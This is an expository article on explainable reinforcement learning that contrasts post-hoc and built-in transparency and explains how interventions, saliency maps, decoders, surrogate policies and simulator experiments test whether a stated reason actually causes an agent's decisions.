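# Post-hoc and built-in transparency in learning agents, and the causal analysis of their decisions

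## What post-hoc and built-in transparency are, and what counts as a causal test

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning research that studies why learning agents act as they do. An agent is a system, such as a program that plays video games or the controller of a robot arm, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Researchers explain agents in two broad ways. They can train the agent for performance alone and apply separate tools to it afterwards, which gives post-hoc transparency, or they can design it to expose variables or rules that a person can read, which gives built-in transparency. Supporters of built-in designs often claim that only these designs let anyone test an explanation experimentally, by changing the stated reason to see whether the decision changes too.

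### The agent and its parts

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions without being told which is right, and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Its policy is the learned rule it uses to turn observations and memory into actions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formal setting, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Many agents receive only a partial view of the state, called an observation, and need some memory to make up for the rest.

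Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, a paper on agents trained to act on their own reports, write this arrangement in two lines:

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, mₜ)

πₜ = h(mₜ)

Here x is the observation, m the agent's internal state and π the policy's output at time t. The functions f and h are usually neural networks with learned weights. Whatever the agent has seen can affect its action only through m, so in principle m contains the reason for the action. In practice, m is a long list of unlabeled numbers. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes suddenly. Its engineers need to know whether an animal crossed the road or a sensor failed, and they cannot tell which by looking at the numbers.

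### How surveys draw the line

Most surveys of the field call built-in transparency "intrinsic". In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) sort methods by when the explanation arises. An intrinsic model is one whose builders limited its complexity at training time so that people can follow it, such as a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training, and they say the analyst does this "by creating a second, simpler model". Their examples are surrogates, which are simpler models that imitate the original, and saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that seem to have mattered most.

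Rajapakse and colleagues still describe this division as the common one. Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers, similarly distinguishes policies that are interpretable by design from explanations generated after the learning phase. But the wording varies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) leaves out timing and contrasts building an understandable model directly with creating an additional model to explain an existing one. Glanois et al., in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, contrast a property of a model with an operation that somebody performs. Lee (2019), in *Complementary Reinforcement Learning Towards Explainable Agents*, follows the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, for whom transparency comes from analysing internal mechanisms and post-hoc interpretability from analysing behaviour. Someone who examines the inside of an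 ordinary trained network is therefore looking for transparency by Lipton's definition, but doing post-hoc work by Puiutta and Veith's.

The usual reason for explaining an agent afterwards, rather than building it to be transparent, is performance. Puiutta and Veith describe a trade-off in which simple models are easier to follow but do worse at the task. Their leading example, PIRL, gives more mixed results. It writes the policy as a short program in a readable language. On a car-racing simulator, the program was slower round the track than a neural network, but it steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks it had not met in training. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns against choosing between adding explanation modules and designing for explanation from the start merely by assuming that such a trade-off exists.

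### Timing and wiring

The surveys' labels combine two questions. The first is whether the explanation arose during training or after it. The second is whether the computation of the action depends on the variables that appear in the explanation. If it does, those variables are on the causal path, and changing them can change the action. The answers to the two questions often coincide, which is presumably why one label has seemed enough, but sometimes they differ.

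Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, provide a clean case. Their agents learn Q-values, estimates of the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state, and pick the action with the highest estimate. Alongside the Q-values they train a "belief map", H, which records how often the agent should expect to visit each future state. Every time training updates a Q-value it updates H by a matching rule, adding up visits where the Q-rule adds up rewards. Multiply each expected visit by the reward available there, sum the products, and the Q-value comes out:

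Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] · R(s′, a′) = Q(s, a)

For agents that keep their values in a table and start from zero, they prove that this equality holds at every step of learning, so the map agrees exactly with the agent's own values. The proof fails for neural networks, where they rely on experiments. The map arises during training "without altering what is learnt". The agent acts on Q alone, so overwriting H with random numbers would not change its behaviour.

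Timing matters in that paper for a different reason. Yau and colleagues prove that when several policies are equally good, no tool can recover the expected future from the value estimates afterwards. Their proof uses a toy chain in which an upper and a lower route both end with a total reward of 2, so a value of 2 at the start could refer to either route. The theorem concerns what a value estimate contains, and one can still run the trained agent to see where it goes. But what an agent does can differ from what its training recorded. In blackjack, an agent trained on a small fixed set of past games stopped drawing cards too early because, according to the belief map, it overestimated its chance of going bust. The map is therefore informative even though it plays no causal part in the agent's decisions.

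The merged labels also lead surveys to classify the same method differently. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named parts and estimates the future value of each. Puiutta and Veith list it as post-hoc, while *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it "non-post-hoc". If the agent adds up these estimates to choose its action, they are on the causal path under either label. Puiutta and Veith classify PIRL as intrinsic, while Saulières classifies it as a surrogate because the search for the program imitates a trained network.

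Sources also disagree about Lee's own method, which Lee calls transparent and Puiutta and Veith classify as post-hoc. The method derives a second agent from a neural agent. The second agent judges possible plans using a stored list of valuable state changes, and a person can add or delete entries. Both labels have some justification, because the second agent still takes its candidate actions from the neural one, and only the judging can be inspected.

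*Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) comes closest to identifying the difficulty of classifying copied policies. A readable policy copied from a trained agent can count as intrinsic, but a similar copy counts as post-hoc when its purpose is to explain the original agent. The copied rules are part of the decision process only if they control the robot, in which case editing a rule changes the robot's behavior. If the original network is still in control, the edit changes only the description of that network.

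A loose definition can hide the same gap in built-in transparency. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) counts a model as intrinsically explainable if it contains a part that generates explanations during prediction, but the definition does not require the prediction to use that part.

### Observation, intervention, counterfactual

Describing exactly how a system's parts affect one another takes some mathematics of causation. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses structural causal models for this. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and some outside noise, and a probability distribution over the noise.

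An intervention forces X to the value x by replacing the equation that normally computes X with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. The resulting distribution of Y is written P(Y | do(X = x)). It differs from P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among the cases where X happened to be x. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with sailors and scurvy. P(healthy | fruit) is the probability that a sailor who ate fruit is healthy, while P(healthy | do(fruit)) is the probability that a sailor is healthy when the whole crew has to eat fruit. Suppose that officers ate most of the fruit and also slept in dry cabins. Then the fruit-eaters would look healthier partly because of the cabins, and the two probabilities would differ.

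A counterfactual is a question about one particular case, such as whether a sailor who ate meat and fell ill would have stayed well if he had eaten fruit. To answer it, one keeps the noise as it was in his case, changes only the equation for his diet, and works out the result. Deng and colleagues note that nobody can generally collect such data in reality, because the sailor lives only once. Software agents are a partial exception, because an engineer who has saved the agent's state, its simulated surroundings and the seed of its random numbers can restore all of them and rerun the same moment with a single variable changed. With a physical robot or a live website, the engineer may be able to restore the agent's state but not the state of the world around it.

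Causal theorists describe observation, intervention and counterfactual as the three rungs of a "ladder of causation", and data from a lower rung are generally not enough to answer a question on a higher one. The term "counterfactual explanation" can therefore mislead. Deng and colleagues point out that researchers use it for many methods that change a model's input and look at how the output changes, and that it need not imply a causal model.

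### A robot and two doors

An invented example shows how much observing a variable inside an agent can differ from intervening on it. A robot stands before two doors. Its internal variable m is "left" or "right" with equal probability, and the robot goes through the corresponding door. A display on its chest, z, copies m.

A visitor who watches a thousand runs will see the robot go left every time the display reads "left". In symbols, P(left | z = left) = 1. If the visitor then fixes the display at "left" regardless of m, the robot still acts on m, which is "left" half the time. So P(left | do(z = left)) = 0.5, the same rate at which the robot went left before the intervention.

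Next, an engineer rewires the robot so that m sets z and z determines the action. Watching the robot doesn't reveal the change, but intervening does, because fixing the display at "left" now sends the robot left on every run.

| | Action computed from m | Action computed from z |
|---|---|---|
| P(left \| z = left) | 1 | 1 |
| P(left \| do(z = left)) | 0.5 | 1 |
| P(left \| do(m = left)) | 1 | 1 |

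The counterfactual version concerns a single run in which the display showed "right" and the robot went right. If the display had shown "left" and m had been the same, the robot with the original wiring would still have gone right, but the rewired robot would have gone left.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the decision, and an explanation can sound convincing without being faithful. Surveys often measure a weaker property with a similar name. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model's true prediction. The chest display would pass any fidelity test based on observation.

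Roy and colleagues define two kinds of faithfulness for a variable z that reports something about the agent. Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour is consistent with the reported value when nobody interferes. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which, if someone changes z to a new value z′, the behaviour becomes consistent with z′ and no longer with z. Both definitions require prior agreement about which behaviour goes with which value. This is trivial with doors, but if the report is "the bridge ahead is unsafe", somebody has to decide beforehand what a robot with that reason would do.

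Both robots have perfect correlational faithfulness, but the one that acts on m has no causal faithfulness, despite the 0.5 in the table. That score comes from the half of the runs on which the display would have read "left" anyway, so fixing it changed nothing. Only the other runs, on which m was "right" and the visitor set the display to "left", test causal faithfulness, and on those the robot ignored the display every time.

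Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose a third robot computes its action from z with probability q and from m otherwise. Without intervention, z and m agree, so the display matches the action on every run whatever q is, and q can be measured only by intervening. Under intervention, P(left | do(z = left)) = 0.5 + 0.5q, and among the runs where the visitor actually changed the reading, the share in which the action follows the display is q.

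This matters most when conditions change. Suppose the wire that copies m to the display breaks and the display sticks at "left". The original robot still chooses doors as before, but the display, which had always been right, is now wrong half the time. Roy and colleagues want causal faithfulness for a related reason. It lets a user check at runtime, by intervening, whether the agent is committed to its report, which they consider especially useful in situations unlike those of training.

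### The claim, premise by premise

An early version of the claim is in Lee's paper. Post-hoc interpretability, he writes, may help people judge how reliable an agent is, but it gives them no way to fix its mistakes, whereas they can correct a transparent agent selectively. Deng and colleagues add that post-hoc explanations "often rely on correlations". Put as an argument, the claim runs:

1. To test whether a stated reason produced a decision, someone must change the variable that carries the reason and see whether the decision follows.
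2. The variables in a post-hoc explanation lie outside the computation that produces the decision.
3. Therefore only built-in transparency allows the test.

The example of the doors makes it hard to reject the requirement that a causal test change the variable, but it leaves open where that variable is. If the robot supposedly goes left because the right-hand door is locked, a tester could look for a number inside the robot that represents the lock and change it, or could unlock the door itself.

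The premise that post-hoc variables lie outside the computation is the easiest to dispute. It holds for the chest display, and for any decoder (a small model trained to read a named quantity from an agent's internal state) as long as the agent doesn't use the decoder's output. But "post-hoc" describes when somebody applied a tool, and the tool may find a variable that was already part of the computation. In the original robot, m is such a variable. Nobody designed it to be read, yet setting it to "left" sends the robot left every time. Roy and colleagues accept that taking a trained network apart can, in the best case, uncover the "actual causal processes" at work in it. They object that this takes many hours of human labour, for results that often cover a handful of neurons or circuits in one network.

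Some developers of post-hoc methods also call them causal. *CausalXRL* (2026) presents a post-hoc framework that learns a causal graph over readable features of the agent's task, and its developers plan to let experts edit the graph and simulate the resulting changes in policy. Such a simulation tests the agent only if the real agent would respond as the graph predicts. Rajapakse and colleagues intervene on the training data instead. They remove one type of behaviour from a set of recorded runs, train a new policy on the remainder, and measure what changes. The policies they compare are stand-ins trained on the original agent's behaviour, so the results apply to the agent itself only indirectly.

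The conclusion also assumes that built-in designs send the decision only through their readable variables. The third robot shows how that could fail. With q = 0.2, its builder could truthfully say that the display is part of the computation, but on four runs in five the display would not affect the robot's decision.

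## Testing an agent from outside: saliency maps and changes to its environment

Someone who cannot read an agent's internal variables can still change its input and observe its behavior. They can change either the image on the agent's screen or the world that the image depicts. Both are interventions, and both can be used on an ordinary trained network with no readable parts. But they are suited to different questions, and much of the early work on explaining agents altered images to draw conclusions about the world.

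### How a perturbation saliency map works

The most direct way to make a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that matter most to a model, is by perturbation. Take an agent that plays a video game from the screen image x, and let ℓ(x) be its logits, the raw scores from which it chooses an action. The analyst then

1. runs the policy on x and records ℓ(x);
2. blurs or masks one small region r, which gives an altered image xᵣ;
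3. runs the same policy on xᵣ and records ℓ(xᵣ);
4. shades the region by the size of the change, S(r) = ‖ℓ(x) − ℓ(xᵣ)‖;
5. restores the image and moves on to the next region.

Suppose the logits for "left" and "right" are 2.0 and 1.0. Blurring the ball changes them to 1.2 and 1.6, a difference of (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Blurring the displayed score instead changes them to 2.0 and 0.9, a difference of length 0.1. The saliency map is therefore bright at the ball and dim at the score.

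Saulières, in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists two alternatives to perturbation. Gradient methods calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, and attention methods use the weights that some networks assign to parts of their input.

Blurring the ball tests the causal effect of pixels on the agent's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes a causal chain from the state of the game to the pixels, then to the logits and the action. A saliency method changes the pixels but leaves the game as it was, so blurring the ball is not the same as removing it from the game. The altered image is often one that the game could never produce, and nothing in training determined how the network should respond to it.

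The choice of blur or mask also affects the results. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI rather than agents, warns that perturbation tests are sensitive to the size of the altered regions and to what replaces them. Earlier work on image classifiers found that filling regions with a fixed value can distort the results.

Gradient methods can miss a cause. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 games console so that gradients could pass through it and be compared with its known wiring. In Space Invaders the joystick moves a cannon, but the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index, so the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero, as if the joystick did nothing. When they smoothed the position step, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. This experiment explains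 the console, not a trained player. They built the machine because nobody has a wiring diagram of a trained network to check a saliency map against.

### Pixels, game states and concepts

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what each one alters.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concepts under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | unchanged | unchanged | adding noise that a person would not notice |
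| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | unchanged | reflecting the board across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | moving the player to a new position |

Most saliency methods produce distortions. In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that unintentionally alters relevant things besides its target. Whether an intervention is fat-hand therefore depends on the hypothesis being tested, which determines what is relevant. For example, sliding the wall of bricks in a game sideways preserves the gap in the wall but changes the gap's distance from the ball.

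Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers to see how researchers were using saliency maps. In 11 of the papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on such maps. All 46 treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further or more direct experimental evidence. For one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the route. The agent went past without eating it. Some of the other claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

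Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims based on saliency maps in a fixed form: a set of concepts is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They tested three such claims on agents trained with A2C, a standard method, using versions of the games Breakout and Amidar whose state they could edit.

In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and can open a tunnel to reach the top layers. Saliency maps of trained agents often show a bright tunnel, and a popular explanation was that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the brightness should follow the tunnel when the wall moves. Atrey and colleagues slid the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became dimmer on the map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.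 Because the brightness depended heavily on location, it was not evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general. They did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so it might still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually encounters them.

In the maze game Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be brighter on the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. In the perturbation saliency maps, closer enemies were slightly brighter when nobody interfered with the game, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so distance alone apparently did not produce the brightness. This experiment also measured the map and not the agent's behavior, so it doesn't show that the agent ignored its enemies.

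Only the remaining case study, on the game Amidar, measured behaviour. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, although a player does not need the score to cross the maze. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it every few steps with a random number, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. Over 50 samples of 1,000 steps, each alteration changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early. The score's brightness hardly changed, and the change in brightness was at best weakly related to the change in reward, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.27 for the method that masks whole objects.

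The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which changes to the score would harm the agent's play. The altered games showed this without requiring access to the network, but they don't explain why those changes did harm. The agent may have used the score to look up its next move, as Atrey and colleagues suspected, or the odd numbers may simply have made the screen unfamiliar.

### Saliency as a source of predictions

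More recent work combines saliency maps with experiments. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, average over a fixed set of 50 images, and track each object's share during training. They acknowledge that these profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature, so they also test the agent's behaviour.

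For Breakout they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the values of actions, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and calculated

Δr = (reward in the altered game − reward in the original) / reward in the original.

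A value of 0 means no change and −1 means the agent scored nothing. DQN and QR-DQN agents approached −1 during training, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

This is better evidence than a bright patch, because the profile led to a prediction that could have failed. But it supports only a narrow conclusion. New colours don't change the state of the game, so the test is a distortion under Atrey and colleagues' classification, and it reveals a dependence on how bricks look. No one intervened on the saliency either, and the algorithms differ in other ways that might have made two of them fragile.

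Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with two balls and had each agent choose between them in 100 trials. The agents more often chose the ball that had received more saliency, even after the balls had swapped colours. Some pursued a ball that had never earned them any reward, which their game scores alone would not have revealed.

Other researchers test agents by editing the game instead of using saliency maps. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games. The collection had grown to more than 224 variations on more than 33 games by the time of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). The software changes the game state directly by altering the console's memory. Most of the variations make the game easier. An agent may do worse in a harder game because of the difficulty, but a person who had learned the intended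 task would do at least as well in an easier one. An agent that does worse in an easier game has probably learned a shortcut, like the Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

### Experiments in a simulator

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, turned tests of this kind into a general method with three components: an agent in its environment, a simulator, and a causal reasoning engine. They write the agent and its environment as four equations:

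wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω), oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω), aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

Here w is the state of the world, o is the observation, m is the agent's memory and a is its action. All the randomness comes from the seed ω, so the simulator can rerun any moment with one thing changed. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would work badly on agents with memory, because the agents can remember earlier interventions. A simulator can avoid this by restoring the memory before each test.

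The causal reasoning engine is software for working out what the results imply. An analyst chooses a few variables, such as "the agent takes the left path", writes each hypothesis as a structural causal model, and takes the probabilities from simulated runs. The analyst can then use the engine to answer questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. The method also permits changes inside the agent, but in their six examples Déletang and colleagues changed only the environment and the agent's behaviour.

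In one example, two agents learned to fetch a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always corresponded to the pill's side. Agent B trained with every combination of floor and side. In mazes with the same pairing as Agent A's training, both agents went left in 99.6% of the runs with the pill on the left. The analysts then moved the pill independently of the floor.

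| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| P(goes left \| pill is on the left) | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| P(goes left \| do(pill on the left)) | 0.536 | 0.996 |

Agent A's figure follows from the formula for an intervention on the pill:

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) · P(floor),

where the sum runs over the two types of floor. Because A goes by the floor, the probability inside the sum is about 1 for one floor and about 0 for the other. Each floor occurs half the time, so the total is about 0.5. Setting the floor confirmed this, since it fixed A's turn in about 99% of runs and left B's near half and half.

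### The leader and the follower

In another example, the question is which of two agents causes the other's behaviour. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor, and at each step both move left or right. One is the leader and picks a direction at random. The other tries to match the leader within the same step, but moves at random 10% of the time. Because both move at the same moment, an observer can't tell from timing which one is the leader.

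For simplicity, we can treat the random moves as a mismatch on one step in ten. The probability that both go left is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, whether blue or red leads. In either case, the probability that both go right is also 0.45, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.05. An analyst therefore can't learn which one leads by watching them, no matter how many steps they observe.

Now the analyst pushes the red agent to the left. If red is the leader, blue will try to copy it, but if blue is the leader, blue will choose as it always does:

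P(blue left | do(red left), red leads) = 0.9

P(blue left | do(red left), blue leads) = 0.5

If the two hypotheses start at even odds, Bayes' rule turns these into probabilities for each. If blue goes right, the probability that blue leads rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. If blue goes left, it falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36. With probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated runs, Déletang and colleagues obtained 0.823 and 0.361. A single match is weak evidence that red leads, because blue would go left half the time even if it were leading. Repeating the push can give stronger evidence. Each match multiplies the odds in favour of red by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so ten matches in a row would bring them to about 357 to 1.

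The analyst identified a cause without looking inside either agent, but only by choosing between two hypotheses fixed in advance. If both agents were instead obeying a hidden signal light, pushing red would have no effect on blue, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that blue leads. Pushing blue as well would expose the mistake, but the analyst would have to think of doing it. Déletang and colleagues considered finding the right hypotheses and experiments the main difficulty of their method, and they were unsure how to automate that search.

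The method also depends on being able to rerun the agent. In another example, the analysts saw a single run in which an unknown agent entered a room through an open gate and took a red pill. They asked which pill it would have taken if the other gate had been open, and answered "red" with probability 0.992. They could answer only because they had trained one agent that preferred red pills and one that preferred green, and assumed that the unknown agent was like one of them. They conclude that without such a reference group, nobody can make meaningful counterfactual claims about an agent known from one run.

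### Learning a causal model by asking

Letting a program choose the experiments can reduce the labour. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes a module that gives an agent a starting situation and a plan, has it carry out the plan in a simulator, and records how many steps succeed and the final situation. For a delivery robot, the plan might be to drive a truck from place 1 to place 2, from place 2 to place 3, and then from place 2 to place 1. The robot completes two steps and stops with the truck at place 3, which is evidence that it can drive a truck only from the truck's current location.

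The module works out each action's preconditions and effects from many such queries. It intervenes on the world by choosing the starting situation, and on the agent's decisions by choosing the plan. This matters when the agent's past runs lack variety. If a robot has only ever delivered blue crates, a program that learns from past runs may conclude that a crate has to be blue. The module can test this by starting the robot with a crate of another colour.

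Verma and Srivastava prove that the resulting model contains all the causal relationships in the agent's true model and no others. The proof holds only if the agent stays the same throughout, the situation is fully observable, and every action has a definite outcome. The user must also supply the vocabulary and define each term, while the agent supplies the list of its actions. In their experiments, the number of queries grew with the size of the vocabulary and the number of actions, from 17 in a simple domain with three actions to 535 in one based on the card game FreeCell.

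The model describes when an agent can carry out an action and what the action changes. It does not describe why the agent would choose that action on its own, because the module chooses the plans. To test whether a stated reason produced a decision, an analyst still has to vary that reason while the agent decides freely.

### What tests from outside leave open

The maze and the altered Amidar scores show that a causal test does not always require built-in transparency. If the supposed reason for a decision is a feature of the environment, such as the floor or the position of a pill, an analyst can change that feature and see whether the decision changes, even if the agent is an opaque network.

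Such tests cannot distinguish between two internal processes that respond in the same way to every test. Agent B, which passed with all four combinations of floor and pill, may have learned to go to the pill wherever it is, or it may have memorized the correct turn for each combination. Neither more runs of the same four mazes nor closer analysis of the results would show which it learned, but putting the pill in a new place might.

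Moving an agent during a run can help show whether it stores information in internal memory or in its position. Déletang and colleagues compared two agents that saw a cue at the start of a wide corridor, which determined the direction they had to turn at the end. Only one had internal memory, yet both succeeded in at least 97% of undisturbed runs. The analysts suspected that the agent without memory used the cue to choose a wall, stayed near it, and later turned towards it, so that its position stored the cue. To test this, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the correct end in 99.6% of runs, while the agent without memory did so in 10.7% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other.

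That test worked because the second agent stored its information where an analyst could reach it. The robot with a display on its chest does not, and when someone locks a door, it responds the same way under either wiring.

The difference may have no practical consequences if the robot meets only tested conditions and its parts keep working. It matters when a part fails, such as the wire to the display, or when an engineer needs to know which part to change to correct a fault. It also matters when some feature was the same in every test. For example, an agent whose good behaviour depends on a peculiarity of the simulator will keep passing tests in that simulator, and nobody will discover the dependence until the agent runs somewhere else.

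When tests miss a flaw in an agent, the most common reason is probably that nobody tried the situation that reveals it. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect a reward from anywhere in a square room and another to collect it only from the southern quarter. With the reward in the south, both succeeded in more than 98% of runs. When the researchers moved the reward elsewhere, the first agent did as well as before, while the second succeeded in 71% of runs with the reward in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. They suggest dividing the room into smaller areas for a closer look, but accept that testing every case in a class of environments is not feasible. Any conclusion about the untested cases therefore rests on an assumption about how the agent works.

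## Explanations computed beside the decision: decoders, surrogate policies and fitted causal models

Experiments on an agent's surroundings do not show how the agent works inside, so researchers often build a second program to describe it. They may train a decoder on the agent's memory, train a simpler policy to copy its choices, or fit a causal model to records of its play. In each case, the explanation comes from a separate computation from the one that selects the agent's action. This separation is the strongest argument for the claim that only built-in transparency permits a causal test, and it is clearest in decoders.

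### The missing path from report to action

To build a decoder for a robot that remembers whether a door is locked, an engineer records the robot's memory at many moments, together with the true state of the lock at each. The engineer then trains a small model g to recover the state of the lock from the memory. The decoder adds a third equation to the two that Roy and colleagues use for an agent:

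mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, mₜ)

πₜ = h(mₜ)

zₜ = g(mₜ)

The intervention do(z = z′) replaces the third equation and leaves the other two alone. Since z does not appear on the right-hand side of either, every action and every later memory state comes out as it would have done anyway:

P(aₜ | do(zₜ = z′)) = P(aₜ)

Roy and colleagues therefore call causal faithfulness "structurally impossible" for an ordinary decoder. Greater accuracy cannot help, because it does not change the decoder's wiring. In their experiments, reports from ordinary decoders matched undisturbed behavior about as well as reports from agents trained to use their reports. Feeding a decoder's output back to the agent as input barely helped, because the agent's memory already held the same information.

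A decoder's output can affect what the agent does next only through something outside the agent. Suppose a safety driver watches the decoder's display and brakes whenever it shows "pedestrian". Changing the display then changes what the car does next, but only because the driver reacts to it, so anyone testing the car has to hide the display from the driver first.

Roy and colleagues add that a decoder can reveal only that information is present in the memory, which does not mean that the agent uses it. Imagine a delivery robot whose memory holds two numbers, one for its battery charge and one for the lock on a door. It takes a detour if the door is locked and ignores the battery. Batteries tend to run low in the evening, when a caretaker locks up, so the door is locked on 90% of low-battery trips and on 10% of the others. A decoder that reads the charge perfectly will then predict the detours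 quite well:

P(detour | z = low) = 0.9

P(detour | z = high) = 0.1

An engineer who saw only these figures might conclude that a low battery causes detours. Editing the decoder's output would not correct the mistake, because the edit would have no effect on the route whether or not the robot used battery charge to choose it. Changing the battery number in the memory could correct it, because the route would change only if the robot used that number.

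The impossibility therefore applies to the report z, but not to everything it describes. If a decoder helps a researcher find the part of the memory that stores the lock, they can change that part directly, as later experiments on trained networks do.

This holds regardless of when the decoder was trained. Developers sometimes train a decoder alongside the agent and use the decoder's errors to adjust the agent's weights as well, because this can help the agent form a useful memory. The agent then learns something different from what it would have learned without the decoder, but when it runs, z is still not an input to anything.

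### Copying a policy

A surrogate imitates the whole decision instead of reading out one quantity. In the usual method, behavioral cloning, the analyst records the states an agent meets and the action it takes in each, then trains a classifier to predict the action from the state. If the classifier is a small decision tree, a person can read it as a set of rules, such as "if fuel is low and the station is to the east, go east".

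Because the training data come from the original agent's runs, they contain few examples of states that the agent avoids. A copy that makes one mistake may enter such a state and make more. Even a copy that differs from the original on 1% of steps, independently each time, will make at least one different choice in about 63% of 100-step runs.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) tests whether policies that behave identically also work the same way internally. The experiment used a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Gross, Betten and Spieker computed an optimal policy, listed its action in every state, and trained 100 neural networks on that list, changing only the random seed.

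Passengers appear at random, so a sample of runs could make two different policies look the same. Gross and colleagues instead used a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of every outcome, to map every state each network could reach. These maps were identical for 82 of the 100 networks, and all 82 finished the five jobs with probability 1.

When the researchers ranked the ten input features by gradient saliency, the rankings differed between networks. On its own this is thin evidence of different inner workings. Gradient methods can miss a cause, and the published rankings all have the same four features at the top, in varying order. Lengthening the task gave better evidence. Five networks that had been indistinguishable now had very different chances of completing every job:

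| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Network 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Network 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Network 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| Network 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Optimal policy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The networks had learned different functions that gave the same outputs in every situation the five-job task could produce. A readable surrogate fitted to the same behavior would be another such function, so its agreement with a network would not show that the two reach their decisions in the same way.

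Gross and colleagues conclude that identical behavior can have several equally valid explanations, which is true when the behavior is the only evidence. But which inputs network 3 depends on is a matter of fact, and someone with access to the network can help establish it by changing those inputs.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally against explaining a model with a copy. She discusses models that make predictions in courts and hospitals, but the argument also applies to agents. If the copy disagrees with the original 10% of the time and users can't tell when, they have little reason to trust any of its explanations. If the copy were completely faithful, "the explanation would equal the original model", and the original would be unnecessary.

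When choosing what to deploy, it makes sense to use a readable model if it does the job as well as an opaque one. Rudin thinks readable models often do as well when the data consist of meaningful features, and cites a three-rule model that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts. An agent that acts on raw camera images is a harder case, although she expects some forms of interpretability are possible there too.

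Explaining a model requires distinguishing what it outputs from how it computes the output. A copy could match the original model on every possible input but reach its answers by different steps, so it could replace the original without explaining how the original works.

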